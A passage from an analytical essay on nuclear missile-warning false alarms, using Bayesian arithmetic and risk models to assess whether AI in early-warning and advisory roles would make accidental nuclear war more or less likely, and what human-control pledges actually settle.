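share of alarms that are real = a / (a + f),

where a is the expected number of attacks in a period and f is the expected number of serious false alarms in the same period. The first column of results below uses the four threat assessments in 18 months, or 2.7 a year. The other columns assume much better systems.

| Assumed chance of attack | 2.7 false alarms a year | One a decade | One a century |
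|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.004% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 0.04% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 per year | 0.4% | 9% | 50% |
| Crisis: 1% in one month | 4% | 55% | 92% |
| Crisis: 10% in one month | 31% | 92% | 99% |

With one false alarm a decade, an alarm in a quiet year is almost certainly false, while the same alarm in a severe crisis is probably real. Engineers can change the false-alarm rate, which sets the column, but the row depends on what leaders believe about an opponent's intentions. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when forces move and crews are nervous. If they rose from one a century to one a decade, the probability in the fourth row that an alarm is real would fall from 92% to 55%.

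Leaders can misjudge how likely an attack is before an alarm sounds. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had produced the report with a large language model, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The incident did not involve missile warning, but a similar mistake could affect how leaders interpret an alarm. If a false report persuaded them that the chance of attack had risen from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1% that month, their estimate of the odds that the next alarm was real would be about 120 times higher.

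The table also treats all alarms as equally convincing, but Petrov took the number of missiles into account. Suppose that half of all satellite faults would show only a few missiles, but only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin that way. Seeing only a few missiles would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.5, or 1/50, and would divide the odds of a real attack by 50. The inference is reasonable but risky, because an opponent might begin with one or two missiles aimed at radars or command posts. Russian officers had that possibility in mind in 1995.

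### Estimates of the risk of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to calculate the yearly risk of nuclear war from a mistake or a crisis. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman did so by multiplying four numbers. He put the yearly rate of events that could start a major crisis at about 6%, based on three in 50 years. He estimated that one in three of these events would grow into a crisis as serious as the one over Cuba in 1962, that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use had a 10% to 50% chance of growing into a full-scale war. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The first number has some historical basis, but the last two are opinions, and the whole range in the result comes from them.

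In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In the model, false alarms from warning systems occur at random, and each has to pass several checks before leaders launch missiles in response. Using public data on past alarms and crises, they estimated the annual probability of such a war, with a 90% range of about 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold spread.

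Much of the difficulty is in estimating the chance that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm. Nobody launched in the five incidents described above (one in 1979, two in June 1980, and one each in 1983 and 1995). If the incidents were independent and comparable, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is still 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The record of false alarms is too short to support a much lower figure, so anyone who gives one has to base it on knowledge of the procedures and the people.

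### What can be tested

| Step in the evaluation | What operators can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to single launches | Watch missile tests and space launches | Observe types that an opponent has never flown |
| Sensitivity to a large attack | Run simulations and exercises | Observe hundreds of real missiles, with jamming and damaged sensors |
| False-alarm frequency | Replay recorded data and run new software silently beside the old | Show that false alarms occur less than once a century, which would take about 300 years |
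| Human checks | Run drills and insert test alerts | Observe leaders who believe that an attack is under way |
| Comparative trial | Compare workload and speed | Compare how often wars occur |

Test launches are valuable because they provide real data. If the American system had detected every one of 55 Soviet launches in one year, the lower 95% confidence limit on its sensitivity would have been about 95%. But that figure would apply only to known missiles fired one or a few at a time in peacetime. Falcone and colleagues warn that software trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Developers have few real examples of hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight, and must rely heavily on simulated ones.

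Simulation has a further danger in this field because test data can enter the live system and be mistaken for a real attack, as happened in 1979. NORAD afterwards built a separate test centre with no electrical connection to the live system. Replaying recorded data there can test how software handles sunlight, meteors and fires, but it cannot detect a chip that is about to fail in the live system. By 1985, NORAD had worked on the causes of false events, but GAO found that they had not stopped.

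### AI in warning systems as of late 2026

The public record contains many plans for using AI in nuclear command but little evidence of operational use. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that it is not publicly known how any given country uses AI for any given task in nuclear command. Automation itself is not new. American early-warning radars are semi-automatic, and trained staff make the final check on their data.

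Some specific projects are public:

- In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It judges from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether the object is likely to be a missile.
- In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.
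- An earlier project called Pathfinder, which NORAD developed with the same unit, was to combine military, commercial and government sensor data.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the first two projects, and *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes the third. These descriptions give no false-positive rates or sensitivities, and they do not show that the software now decides which warnings reach the president.

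China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require confirmation by two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China "likely lacks" such a requirement. They cite Chinese military writing that stresses fast reaction, and research on AI that combines data from several sensors into one verdict. They also found few proposals for political safeguards against false alarms.

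This evidence is indirect, because research papers show what engineers are studying but may omit secret launch procedures. Richter and Tom acknowledge that no outsider can judge the question with high confidence, and that a system fusing data could still have a separate confirmation rule.

### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

Hruby and Miller see two main benefits of AI in warning systems: it could combine data faster and help distinguish missiles from decoys and natural events. They think AI is likely to make a crisis safer if countries use it with existing sensors and manage the risks.

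In 1979 and 1980, duty officers held about 98 conferences a year on possible threats. If software filtered out 90% of the false alarms and the chance of attack was 1 in 1,000 a year, the share of conferences prompted by a real attack would rise from 0.001% to 0.01%. Officers would have less work and fewer chances to make a mistake, but a leader would have no better reason to launch.

The filter would also have to keep nearly all real missiles. If it discarded 1% of attacks, and attacks came once every 1,000 years, it would miss one attack every 100,000 years on average. That average would not hold against an opponent who knew which missiles or flight paths the software tends to reject.

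False alarms can cause missed attacks. Brown promised Carter that he would make sure repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts, which were confused even after they had recognised the false data, could have dealt with a real attack that followed. Reducing false alarms therefore also helps prevent missed attacks, as long as the filter does not hide real missiles.

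AI might also give leaders more time. Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders currently have about 15 minutes to decide on a response to an intercontinental attack. If software saved two minutes, leaders could use them to wait for radar data. But Hruby and Miller also describe sending an early alert based on satellite data alone when other satellites have already observed launch preparations. Leaders would gain time, but they would begin to deliberate before radar had confirmed anything.

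### Scarce data and hidden errors

Hruby and Miller warn that training data are sparse, that a person may not notice an error in the output in time, and that adequate methods for testing such software did not exist when they wrote. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) adds that advanced models can produce confident output describing things that are not there, and that users often cannot find out why. Saltini concludes that AI is most useful in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight.

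Lin argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have judged the 1979 alarm to be a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains all the signals of one. This depends on where the AI gets its data. No improvement in recognition would have helped an AI that received only the simulated data, but one that also had a separate connection to the satellites and radars could have detected that their data contradicted the simulation, as the officers did.

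A sensor-fusion model that combines satellite and radar data can reduce random errors, but it can also introduce a common-cause error, in which one fault in the model distorts the interpretation of both sources. In 1980 officers could compare NORAD's processed warning with direct displays from the sensors. An operator who sees only "attack, 99%" cannot make that comparison. A safer design would show the combined result beside a separate result from each kind of sensor, and send them over different lines.

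People may also trust the software too much. Falcone and colleagues point out that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time, which may persuade operators that it is more accurate than it is. The unplugged camera's 99.9% accuracy is misleading for the same reason.

Sankaran suggests using AI instead to look for evidence that an alarm is false. Suppose such a program found a convincing innocent explanation for 90% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks. Finding an explanation would then divide the odds of an attack by nine, and finding none would multiply them by nine. Sankaran would train the program on past false alerts, but there are only a handful of serious ones, so nobody could measure those two percentages well. The program would also give an attacker a reason to make an attack look like a familiar malfunction.

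### Using AI to advise leaders

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a different use, in which military planners would ask a model how an opponent might react to each option and humans would make every decision. In an example about bombing a Chinese naval base, the model gives a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the American base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

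Such a model's forecasts could influence how likely leaders thought an attack was, but they would not reduce sensor errors. Researchers would need hundreds of comparable crises to test whether its 2% forecasts come true 2% of the time. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts reactions better than people do. Researchers could test whether it does in conventional conflicts, but they would have to assume that it does in nuclear ones.

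Better information may not produce better decisions either. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans considered a hypothetical war with Iran. Among participants offered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% among those offered one that would kill 2 million. When participants saw both options, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using either one rose to 40%.

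The rule for setting a threshold requires a decision-maker to weigh the harm from each mistake. Many participants in the survey gave almost the same answer when the harm was 20 times as great, although the survey did not test presidents or responses to a warning. Slovic and Lin expect large numbers of AI-generated warnings and reports to make such judgements harder, even when the information is accurate.

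### Launching before or after the attack is certain

Falcone and colleagues would change the policy as well as the technology. The United States keeps the option to launch under attack, that is, to fire its missiles after a warning but before the enemy's land. Nobody can call a ballistic missile back. The proposed alternative, which retired Admiral James Winnefeld named "decide under attack", lets the president prepare forces or give a delayed order, then cancel it if the warning proves false.

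Launching early does not stop the incoming missiles, so the harm from waiting is limited to what the country loses by retaliating later or with fewer weapons. Under the cost rule, if a mistaken launch would be 100 times as harmful as waiting, leaders should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above 99%. In the table of attack probabilities, only the severe crisis with one false alarm a century reaches that level, and no test could establish such a low false-alarm frequency.

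The result changes if a country would lose its whole arsenal by waiting. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike, and the United States also has missiles on submarines. A country with fewer or more vulnerable weapons has more to fear from a missed attack. That may help explain why Chinese technical authors worried mainly about misses, as a 2018 review cited by Richter and Tom found.

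Defenders of launch under attack reply that the option deters attacks. If a serious false alarm occurs once a decade and leaders would launch in response to 1% of such alarms, the policy has a 0.1% chance of causing a mistaken launch each year. If a deliberate attack would do as much harm as a mistaken launch, giving up the option is worthwhile unless doing so raises the chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Nobody can measure either probability, so the disagreement is mostly about how adversaries think.

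A delayed order carries its own danger because it would still take effect if the president were killed or lost contact with the forces. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent might fake an attack across several systems and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel the order. Suppose again that one serious false alarm occurs each decade, and that leaders give a delayed order in 10% of these alarms and cannot cancel 1 in 100 of those orders. The risk of a mistaken strike would be 1 in 10,000 a year, compared with 1 in 100 a year if they launched immediately in the same 10% of cases. This hundredfold reduction assumes that communications fail independently of the false alarm, but an opponent faking an attack would try to cause both together.

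A stricter policy would forbid any irreversible act until someone had confirmed a nuclear explosion. No warning sensor could then start a war by itself, however often it gave false alarms. Leaders would still need the sensors to decide when to take reversible steps, such as moving to safety or getting bombers off the ground. But an opponent can see some of these steps and may mistake them for preparations to attack.

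### What "human control" pledges settle

The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no such statement by early 2025, according to Saltini, although Russian experts broadly agree that human judgement should remain central.

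These pledges rule out letting a computer order a launch by itself, which Lin notes nobody has seriously proposed. Other countries cannot easily verify them, because software is simple to hide and change. The pledges also set no requirements for how much time the person will have, what data they will see, or how often they must be able to recognise a false alarm.

If an officer confirms every warning the software issues, the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, warned that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". In 1979 and 1980, officers did better because they had independent data and time to examine it.

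The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for regular independent reviews of nuclear systems, including the effects of AI. Reviewers could insert false warnings into drills and count how many the officers reject. They could also check whether each officer can still reach the raw satellite and radar data when the display that combines them reports an attack.
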